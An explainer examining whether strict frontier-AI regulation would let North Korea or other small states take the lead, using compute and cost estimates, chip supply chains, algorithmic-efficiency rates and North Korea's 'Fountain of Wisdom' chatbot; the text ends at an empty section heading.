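# Would Regulating Frontier AI Hand the Lead to North Korea or Other Small States? The Evidence and the Nuclear Comparison

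## What is the objection, and which countries is it about?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten firms in the United States build them, and that each system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Governments, campaigners and some of the firms themselves have proposed rules ranging from compulsory safety tests to a complete halt. A common objection to the stricter proposals is that if one country holds its developers back, a hostile or unregulated state that the rules do not bind will carry on and take the lead. North Korea often serves as the example, because it joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, then left it and built the bomb. The usual reply is that such a state could not build a frontier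 model even if it tried.

### Models, weights and chips

To train a model, a developer uses a large cluster of chips to process vast quantities of text and other data. The chips gradually adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its predictions improve. Further rounds of training then reward correct answers and useful behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, which means giving it questions or tasks and collecting the results. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training did. But recent models perform better with more computing time per question, as Ball and Ramakrishnan explain, so a thief with the weights and few chips would get less out of them than the owner does.

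Compute means the computing work used to train or run a model, and also the chips that do it. Researchers measure a training run's compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication.

The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and the developers cannot take back the copies.

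Export controls are government limits on selling chips, or the machines that make them, to named countries. The United States has also applied them to finished models. The magazine Persuasion reports that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, which then had to disable it.

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits every other member not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, those members may share in civilian nuclear technology, under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

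### The objection step by step

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Domestic rules on frontier AI slow the developers who work under them.
2. A state outside the rules does not slow down.
3. That state can reach the frontier.
4. Its lead would be worse than the risk that the rules reduce.

If all four premises hold, strict domestic rules leave the country that adopts them worse off than before. The third premise is the most disputed for small states, and much of the public argument omits it.

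Regulation that slows the leading AI developer could also slow a country like North Korea, even though foreign laws don't apply there. According to an essay in Lawfare, AI knowledge is leaky because competitors copy it, reverse-engineer it and distil it (train their own models on a stronger model's outputs), so a leader who races ahead often speeds up its rivals too. A follower that depends on copying would then slow down when the leader did.

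The strength of the first premise depends on the kind of rule. The lightest kind requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, keep records and submit them to an outside body for audit. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was mostly of this kind. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it would have required safety plans from anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. This threshold determined who would have to comply but did not forbid bigger models.

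Licensing goes further, because a developer needs permission before training or releasing a model. The United States has not gone this far. Koonin (2026) notes in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper, that the presidential order of June 2026 sets up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators and explicitly rules out compulsory licensing.

A cap forbids models above some size or ability, and a pause stops such training for a time. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants an international halt, has proposed a pause on general models that have more than 10^12 parameters, use more than 10^25 FLOP of training, or are expected to exceed the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model (*Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*). Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* distinguishes a simple pause of, say, six months from a "surgical" pause,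 timed for when safety research would benefit most, and a "regulatory" pause, which includes a plan for what governments should do with the time.

These differences matter because a delay gives up the lead only if it lasts long enough for a rival to catch up. If safety tests delay developers by three months but the developers otherwise keep pace with their rivals, a state that was three years behind is still almost three years behind. An indefinite national pause would give even a slow follower enough time, provided it was able to catch up at all.

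### Who makes the objection, and about whom

The Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence Number 020* (2025) records a clear version of the objection, raised at the ethics committee on 1 December 2025. Michael Barrett, a Conservative member, asked two witnesses from the AI company Conjecture to suppose that Canada restricted development and signed treaties with many countries, but Russia or China stayed out. He asked whether Canada's adversaries would then be "proceeding with development in an AI arms race while we just watch". He also asked whether Canada could use its own models for defence against "rogue states", but did not name any. The full exchange is in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

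Gabriel Alfour, Conjecture's chief technology officer, argued that if anyone builds superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability that nobody can control, everyone loses, whichever country builds it. Short of that point, he granted that there is a real race with real gains for those who take part. His first point contradicts the fourth premise, since it means a North Korean superintelligence would be no worse than a Canadian one. But it does little to support purely domestic rules, because a country that stopped alone would still be exposed to everyone else's mistakes. Alfour drew that conclusion himself and called international agreements critical.

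Koonin, a former Under Secretary for Science in the US Department of Energy, gives the argument for the third premise that Barrett left out. He writes that dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions are pursuing frontier AI, that the knowledge is published, and that the compute is for sale. In his view, a determined actor needs no secret industrial complex, since "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". He concludes that rules that slow only the West are "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". He objects to holding back development itself, but he accepts regulation of how people use AI and would require American developers to document tests and incidents for a government body.

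His paper, however, conflates capable models with frontier models. His example of a training run that no inspector could spot is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on a rented cluster. That model is a fourteenth of the size at which PauseAI's proposed limit begins. A small state could plausibly train it undetected, but that does not mean the state could overtake OpenAI or Google.

In another version of the objection, the research moves abroad. Engineers in a country with a pause would work remotely for foreign laboratories, illegal laboratories would rent machines in places with looser rules, and governments there would try to attract the investment. The outside state would not need to have built up its own expertise, because the pause would bring it people and money, but it would still need the chips.

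Some recent statements do name North Korea. In August 2026 the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argued against an NPT for AI, saying the original had not deterred states "with more malign intentions, such as North Korea and Pakistan". The article warns that a halt on new American computing capacity would let other countries surpass America's leading companies, but it does not claim that North Korea would be one of them. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) also name North Korea in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, in a section that they say the AI model Claude largely wrote. They want strict controls to keep hardware, cloud access, software and talent from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That recommendation makes sense only if denial can work, at least for a while. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs has a half-life of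 five to ten years.

American politicians who use the argument usually mean China. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres in March 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warned of a "surrender flag" to China, and Fortune (2026) quotes Senator John Fetterman: "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." Legal scholars have found the same pattern in technology policy more broadly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites *Digital Empires* and other works by Anu Bradford on the contest to regulate technology. Her articles describe how fear of losing a US–China "tech war" adds to the case against stricter rules.

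### The usual reply

PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* answers the objection by pointing to the supply chain. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds all the lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. Governments that control these few points in the supply chain can see large purchases and refuse them. PauseAI's *FAQ* adds that such a model also requires "hordes of engineers with million-dollar paychecks". PauseAI's page on the risks of a pause concludes that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan have enough control over supply to keep AI chips from uncooperative states.

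This argument comes from a campaign group and relies more on a list of choke points than on any count of what particular states own. PauseAI itself reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC already makes AI chips without ASML's best machines, though it is a few years behind and many of the chips are defective. That leaves a gap, because Western governments cannot block a sale that China decides to make. Still, people with different aims describe the same scarcity. Dodge and Hochberg, who reject AI treaties altogether, say that compute, chip-making tools and trained talent are concentrated in Western and allied hands, though they call enforcement leaky. A second working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) lists several limits on the AI race, including a pool of elite engineers and data scientists that numbers in the hundreds and the capacity of capital markets to finance up to $9 trillion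 of spending in five years.

Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, gave the Canadian committee a more guarded version. According to the openparliament.ca transcript, he said that uranium ore is bulky and that centrifuges are hard to build and hide. Some of these traits also make data centres easier to regulate, but published weights lack them, and he thought software export controls had a poor record.

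These campaigners also don't defend a halt by one country alone. PauseAI warns that national pauses might fail and leave the first human-level AI to an uncooperative state, so it proposes a treaty enforced by sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. ControlAI, which wants superintelligence prohibited, likewise says in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that a domestic ban on data centres would not stop superintelligence from being developed, and prefers conditional agreements that leave no country stranded. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of how often opponents miss this. In it, a supporter proposes a mutual, verifiable pause with China, and the opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would be madness.

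Another reply is that a government that understood superintelligence as suicide would not race to build it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that North Korea flouted international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them on its enemies, because its leaders do not seek their own destruction. This reply depends on what the government believes. The same page concedes that a leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of great power and a 5 per cent chance of death might well try to build superintelligence, and for that case it relies on monitoring and force.

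### Three kinds of "rogue" state, and China

The word "rogue" covers countries with little in common. North Korea is poor and under sanctions. Iran and Russia are also under sanctions, but they are much larger and have far stronger energy industries and universities. The Gulf states, such as the United Arab Emirates, are small and rich, and they can openly buy much of what the others must smuggle. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, is a partner in Stargate, an American data-centre venture that Dodge and Hochberg describe as a $500 billion plan well behind schedule.

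The objection faces a different problem in each case. North Korea is plainly hostile, but its capacity to take the lead is doubtful. A Gulf state has the money, but it is not obvious why its lead would be worse than the risks that a rule reduces, and its data centres depend on chips that Washington can withhold. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from Senator Sanders's office, describes a moratorium bill that would ban exports of AI chips to any country without similar protections. General talk of rogue states can obscure these differences by combining North Korea's hostility with a Gulf state's money.

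China belongs in none of these groups, because it already trains models near the frontier. Lee's *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. That is only one measure, but it makes the third premise credible for China, where the argument depends on trust and on whether Beijing would slow down too. It also means that if American developers gave up their lead, it would go to China, and a small state would have to pass China as well.

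### Leading, catching up and borrowing

"Getting advanced AI" can mean different things. A state might lead the frontier, which means training the best model in the world and doing it again as rivals respond. Or it might reach today's frontier some years late, when better methods and cheaper chips have cut the price. That would not give it the lead, but it could still be dangerous. Dodge and Hochberg recount that by April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. A model with that skill would be useful to an attacker in 2030 wherever old software was still running.

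A state might instead use a model that someone else trained, by downloading it, stealing it or opening an account. This doesn't require a large cluster or a team of elite engineers, and it has already happened. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, as Dodge and Hochberg report. The group didn't need to train its own model. A domestic rule that made developers screen their customers or guard their weights would have hindered the group, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts.

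## What does it take to train a frontier model, and how fast is that getting cheaper?

A state that wants to train its own frontier model needs chips, electricity, money and skilled people, with enough to spare for failed experiments. The best public guide to the amounts is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). That figure is enough to estimate the chips and power a similar run would need.

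### One run on paper

An Nvidia H100, the type of chip used to train Grok 4, can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real clusters fall well short of that because chips wait for data, wait for one another and break down. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 completes about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would therefore need about 160,000 H100s to finish in 90 days.

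Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 roughly doubles that to cover switches and the other computing hardware. The cluster in the example therefore needs about 225 MW. Cooling and power conversion raise the total to about 270 MW.

xAI itself probably got more out of its chips. Epoch AI puts the Grok 4 run at 246 million H100-hours, which comes to 114,000 chips over 90 days and implies about 57 per cent utilisation. These figures rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 GWh of electricity and cost $490 million, at about $2 to rent one chip for an hour. At 40 per cent utilisation the bill would be closer to $700 million. A newcomer might do worse still. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume only 15 to 35 per cent for the main phase of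 training at two Chinese companies, whose export-model chips have slower memory and slower links between chips.

A developer with fewer chips could do the same training more slowly. With 40,000 H100s it would take a year, and by then the leading developers would have more capable models.

No comparable estimate exists for the closed models of 2026, so 5 × 10^26 FLOP is a lower bound for the largest training runs. A new model doesn't always need a larger run than the last one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, though it probably spent more on developing GPT-5 as a whole.

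The leaders' hardware is now far larger than the cluster in the example. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, at about 946 MW, and Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle at about 1,037 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Like the example's 225 MW, the data-centre figures exclude cooling, so either site could power more than four such runs at once. The figures are estimates of capacity, and a company may split a site among many jobs.

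The companies also spread their work over several sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic 1.2 million. It puts SpaceX's AI division, the smallest of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks, at 615,000, nearly four times what the Grok 4 example requires.

### Money and people

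Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that third-quarter rate, it spends the estimated cost of the Grok 4 training run every four or five days. The total includes the cost of serving customers, so only part of it goes to building new models.

The $490 million for Grok 4 is a rental price, and a state under sanctions may not find anyone to rent from. Buying costs much more. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. At the same cost per megawatt, a 225 MW site would cost about $8.5 billion up front. The buyer keeps the hardware after the training run, but first needs the money and a willing seller.

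Leading companies can borrow against expected sales to buy chips now. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure investment in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. A government can tax or print money instead, but chip makers want to be paid in foreign currency.

Salaries take a smaller share than compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. That leaves about $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The workforce is also small relative to revenue. Anthropic's revenue per employee was roughly $14 million in the spring of 2026, so with tens of billions of dollars in total revenue, it can't have had more than a few thousand employees.

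A state could pay that many people more easily than it could find them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, warn that training on large amounts of compute is a difficult engineering problem and that access to the chips does not guarantee a powerful model. The shortage looks severe in the Hoover Institution paper that counts elite AI engineers in the hundreds, but a state trying to catch up needs people who can repeat known methods more than people who can invent new ones.

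### The search before the final run

Before the training run that produces a released model, a company tests ideas on smaller models, generates training data with existing ones and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu worked out how much of the budget this preliminary work takes. They used an earlier estimate for OpenAI and the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish them when they listed their shares in January 2026.

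Final training runs took about 10 per cent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, 23 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. Their share of the FLOP was probably higher, because experiments use chips less fully than final runs do.

A follower that knew exactly what had worked could in theory skip the search and spend a tenth as much as the pioneer. It can learn from papers and rumours, study how a finished model behaves, or train on the model's outputs. Even knowing that something is possible narrows the search. A company that copies would therefore be expected to spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs than the company it copies from.

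MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to imitate Claude's abilities. But MiniMax's high share depends heavily on a single video model. Without that model's training, the share falls to about 12 per cent, which Denain and Wu call a lower bound. Z.ai also trails the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the matter.

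The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had skilled engineers and could read everything their competitors published, but neither avoided most of the experimentation needed before a final training run. For every dollar they spent on final runs, MiniMax spent more than three on other research compute and Z.ai spent about seven. A state that budgets only for the final run is assuming that its first attempt will work.

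Small experiments don't fully replace large ones either. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many improvements look good in small models but disappoint in large ones. A developer with few chips may have no way to tell which improvements will work in large models.

### How an AI chip gets made

The supply chain starts with ASML's best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. The light's short wavelength lets them print finer patterns in a single pass than older machines can.

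Chip manufacturers buy these machines. The most important is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes AI processors for Nvidia and most of its rivals. A factory that has the machines must still carry out hundreds of steps on each silicon wafer with very few faults. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that Western controls on chipmaking equipment are why Huawei and other Chinese firms cannot make AI chips at scale.

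A processor also needs memory that can supply it with data quickly. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that it accounts for 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. TSMC or a specialist firm then mounts the processor and memory stacks side by side in one package.

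Nvidia designs the processor and much of the software and networking equipment that let thousands of chips work as one machine, but it owns no chip factory. Other companies design AI processors too. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which helps Google develop its own AI processors, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, which together have the computing power of 2 million H100s. A buyer that Nvidia refuses could in principle turn to another designer, but most alternatives depend on the same factories and memory makers.

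Huawei has tried hardest to build its own chip supply chain, and it has a huge home market and a government determined to help. Even so, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could drop to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei loses access to foreign memory. No small state has resources close to Huawei's, so small states will have to get their chips from someone else for the foreseeable future.

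### Who ends up with the chips

Epoch AI calculated from customs records in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States. About 10 per cent had gone to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18 per cent or so had gone to all other countries, a good part of it to rich American allies.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A data centre on a country's soil doesn't necessarily give its government a frontier programme, because the owner may be an American company that can cut off the service.

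Smuggling makes these numbers less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI compute. One sign of the trade is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

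By that middle estimate, enough chips were smuggled past the controls to build the Grok 4 cluster four times over. Anyone who argues that governments can deny AI chips to an uncooperative state needs to account for this. But the buyers were in the world's second-largest economy, which has large technology companies, plenty of foreign currency and neighbours through which much legitimate trade already flows. Smuggled chips spread over many buyers also don't automatically form a single cluster. The smuggling shows that a rich, well-connected country can evade the controls on a large scale, but it is weaker evidence that a poor, isolated one could.

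### A formula for catching up

Training a model to a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, because better model designs, data selection and training methods reduce the compute needed each year. Researchers express this reduction as a yearly factor, here called g. If g is 3, a run that needs 300 units of compute this year needs 100 next year and 33 the year after.

To work out how long a state must wait, divide the compute that the original model took by the compute that the state can muster. The result is the gap. After t years the requirement has fallen by a factor of g^t, and the state can do the job once g^t equals the gap. Taking logarithms gives:

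t = ln(gap) / ln(g)

Suppose that a hypothetical state has 1,000 H100s and runs them for 180 days at 40 per cent utilisation. That comes to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4 took about 80 times more, so the gap is 80. With g at 3, the requirement drops from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to about 1.7 × 10^26 after one year, and after four years it has come down to what the state can do. A higher g shortens the wait:

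| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Source of the figure | Years until 1,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average for 2012–2023 | 4.0 |
| 6 | Central estimate from December 2025 | 2.4 |
| 16 | Lower result for 2023–2025 | 1.6 |
| 60 | Higher result for 2023–2025 | 1.1 |

The training run then adds half a year to the wait. The wait is counted from 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, so part of it has already passed.

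The answer depends far more on g than on the number of chips. Because of the logarithms, doubling the state's stock to 2,000 H100s would save only about seven and a half months if g is 3 and under five months if g is 6.

The calculation favours the state by assuming that it devotes every chip to one run, that the run succeeds at the first attempt, and that its engineers know the best methods in the world. If the state instead used 23 per cent of a year's chip time for the final run, matching the share of money MiniMax spent on its own, the gap would grow to nearly 180 and the wait at g = 6 would lengthen from 2.4 to 2.9 years.

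Using Grok 4 as the target, by contrast, makes the estimated time longer. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, GPT-5 came out about a month later and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If a fifth was enough in 2025, the starting gap to that level of ability was a factor of 16, and the state would need only about 1.5 years at g = 6, or 2.5 years at g = 3. The formula also counts only FLOP, so it leaves out what a state that can buy new chips would gain from better hardware. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years.

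### Why the estimates of g differ

Between 1.1 and 4 years is a wide range. The estimates cover different periods, use different models and don't all measure the same thing.

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted ordinary text. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The study covers only pre-training, the first and longest phase, and leaves out the later reward-based training that has produced much of the recent progress.

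Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month result with a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3x a year based on the falling prices of open models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had a different difficulty to solve. Tests of AI models soon become too easy, so no single test covers many years. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of ability. On that scale they described each model with a simple equation:

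ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Models of different sizes from the same family share the same methods, so any difference in their ability should come from compute, and comparing them gives an estimate of k. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell about sixfold a year.

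The weak point is k, which is based on twelve models from one company. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of about 4 a year and Llama 3.1 about 20, and nobody knows why they differ. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. The team excluded models it knew were distilled, because they benefit from the compute used to train a larger one.

That exclusion is debatable for a follower, which can use other people's models to improve its own, no matter who paid for them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures this kind of catching up directly. The institute's leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For each of a series of scores on a widely used index, the analysis takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less compute than any before them, and fits a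 line through them to estimate how fast the compute needed is falling. The median estimate is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's own judgement is about 60-fold.

Trend lines fitted to so few points are unreliable. As the Epoch AI newsletter points out, one of these slopes implies that the compute requirement fell 30,000-fold in a year, which reflects which models happened to be in the data more than any real discovery. MIRI's overall guess for the coming year is a 20-fold fall, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. The newsletter's guess is 10-fold, with a range from 2 to 50, though its writer says that guess might change from day to day.

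Both analyses may overstate how capable newer models are, which would make g look too high. Developers tune their models for the popular tests, so a small recent model can match an older, larger one on the index and still do worse at real work. But the estimate of 3 leaves out a whole phase of training, so it is probably too low for a state that can download strong models and learn from them. For catching up, values between 6 and 20 seem more plausible than either extreme. They would put the 1,000-chip state about 1.5 to 2.4 years behind Grok 4, plus the time the training run takes.

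Another problem affects all of these figures. To find where the gains had come from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute each model then needed. Together, all the minor improvements they tested were worth less than a factor of 10, far below the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had claimed for 2012 to 2023.

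Most of the remaining gain that they could explain came from two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch from an older type of network, which processed text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage was about 8-fold for an easy target and 29-fold for a harder one, and it would keep growing with scale. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain in their reconstruction, on a logarithmic scale.

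If that pattern continues, large developers gain more from new methods than small ones do, and a g measured on large runs overstates the gains for a state with 1,000 chips. But the evidence is thin. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the calculation extends the results to runs about 100,000 times larger. The calculation also leaves out most of the gains from better data, which the Epoch AI newsletter describes as a major source of progress.

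### Why a fixed target is easier than the frontier

All these waiting times are for matching a model from 2025, and Pilz and colleagues explain why that differs from taking the lead. Better efficiency lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also means the same budget buys a better model (the performance effect). The leaders benefit from the performance effect too, and they have larger budgets.

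Training an image classifier to a standard level of accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Anyone with $5 could then match the 2017 classifier, but a company that still spent $1,000 could train a better one.

By the same formula, a state with a fixed number of chips would fall further behind if the leaders kept increasing their training compute, even though its own models would improve every year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If a model one year after Grok 4 used five times as much compute, the gap for the 1,000-chip state would be 400 instead of 80. With g at 6, the state would need 3.3 years to match that model, compared with 2.4 for Grok 4. Even with g at 60, the lag would grow from 1.1 years to about 1.5.

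To stop falling behind, the state would have to expand its compute as fast as the leaders do. By Epoch AI's measure, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Hardware costs and power needs for the leading systems doubled every year in a study of more than 500 AI supercomputers, according to an Epoch AI summary reprinted by Human Progress. If that trend continues, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 GW of power and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

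Recent progress has depended less on larger training runs than these trends imply. The Epoch AI newsletter reports that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. If that continues, the gap will widen more slowly, but it won't close by itself, because the leaders can use better data too.

Some tasks are exceptions because they have a ceiling, beyond which a better model brings little benefit. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. A follower can catch up on such a task because the leader has little room left to improve. If helping someone make a particular weapon were such a task, a state could reach the ceiling with a model far behind the frontier.

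Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest developers to discover dangerous abilities first and others to acquire them later. The delay helps if defenders use the better model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a similar one. Pilz and colleagues think this could work for computer security but doubt it would work for biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

### If the leaders slow down

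The formula treats g as fixed, but g depends on what developers do. If strict rules made the leading companies train or publish less, the efficiency gains that followers rely on might shrink.

Gundlach and colleagues give one reason to expect this. Compute budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year during the period they studied, and they suggest that this growth may explain more of the measured progress than the passage of time does. Some methods help only in large training runs, so part of the gain would disappear if runs stopped growing. The experiments behind new methods also use a lot of compute, as OpenAI's budget showed, and followers get many of the results for free.

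Ending publication would have a different effect from ending training. The largest companies already keep some of their best methods secret, and Pilz and colleagues give this as one reason they stay ahead. If these companies stopped publishing but kept training, g would stay high for them and fall for everyone else, so the gap would widen. If they stopped training, they would stop advancing, and the state could catch up.

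Even then, g would probably not drop to 1, the value at which requirements stop falling. Published methods and downloadable models would remain in use. Universities would keep looking for cheaper ways to train, as would developers in countries without the rules, especially Chinese companies. Restricted budgets might lead more researchers to work on efficiency. Nobody has measured the net effect, because the leading developers have never all slowed down for long enough.

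As a rough example, suppose that g stayed at 6 for one year after Grok 4 and then fell to 2 because the leaders had stopped. The gap of 80 would shrink to about 13 in the first year, but closing the rest would take another 3.7 years. The 1,000-chip state would then need 4.7 years to match a model from 2025, instead of 2.4.

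## Could North Korea train one?

No public evidence shows that North Korea has even 1,000 H100s, let alone the 160,000 needed in the Grok 4 example. But its scientists do publish AI research, and in October 2026 one of its universities exhibited a chatbot.

### The chatbot in Pyongyang

The product's full name is "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom". According to Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*, it appeared at a national IT exhibition that ran in Pyongyang from 19 to 30 October. The AI Technology Research Institute at Kim Il Sung University developed the chatbot with Phurunhanul Trading, a company that also sells smartphones. The chatbot answers questions in Korean and English, but only about science and technology.

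A banner at the exhibition announced the "development of our style generative AI model", and in North Korea "our style" usually means home-made. According to New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*, which draws on an account by 38 North, a website about North Korea run by the Stimson Center in Washington, the team is unlikely to have started from scratch. It more probably built on an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma.

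State television footage gives some support to this view. It showed a classifier that filters questions before they reach the model, and an on-screen notice that bans "questions with socio-political content". 38 North read the notice as a hint that the model can answer far more than users may ask. A model downloaded from abroad would have been trained on foreign text about politics, so its new owners would have good reason to filter questions. But a model trained in Pyongyang could also give answers that a censor dislikes, so the filter doesn't show where the model came from.

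Tom's Hardware lists other possibilities, including a system that retrieves answers from approved documents and an existing model with special instructions. The size of the model and the hardware behind it are unknown. According to 38 North, the chatbot probably runs on a closed domestic network, and some open-weight models work on modest PCs. The chatbot is therefore almost no evidence of how many chips the country has.

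The same institute has been working on a system called Ryongma 1.0, modelled on ChatGPT. It is unclear whether Fountain of Wisdom is Ryongma under another name. *정신 노동까지 대신한다"…북한 최고 엘리트가 개발한 AI 봤더니* (2026), an article in the South Korean business daily 머니투데이, reports on a May 2026 forum where Choi Hyun-kyu, a specialist at a South Korean state institute for science information, described Ryongma. Choi called North Korea a "resource-constrained fast follower" that is good at slimming down and adapting foreign open-source models but has not reached the stage of development that takes huge amounts of capital. He also cautioned that North Korean claims about performance need checking.

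38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) similarly reports that the regime often prefers the easiest path over developing its own technology, for example by reusing open-source projects with few changes. If that holds for language models, North Korea may not want to train one from scratch.

### Old chips

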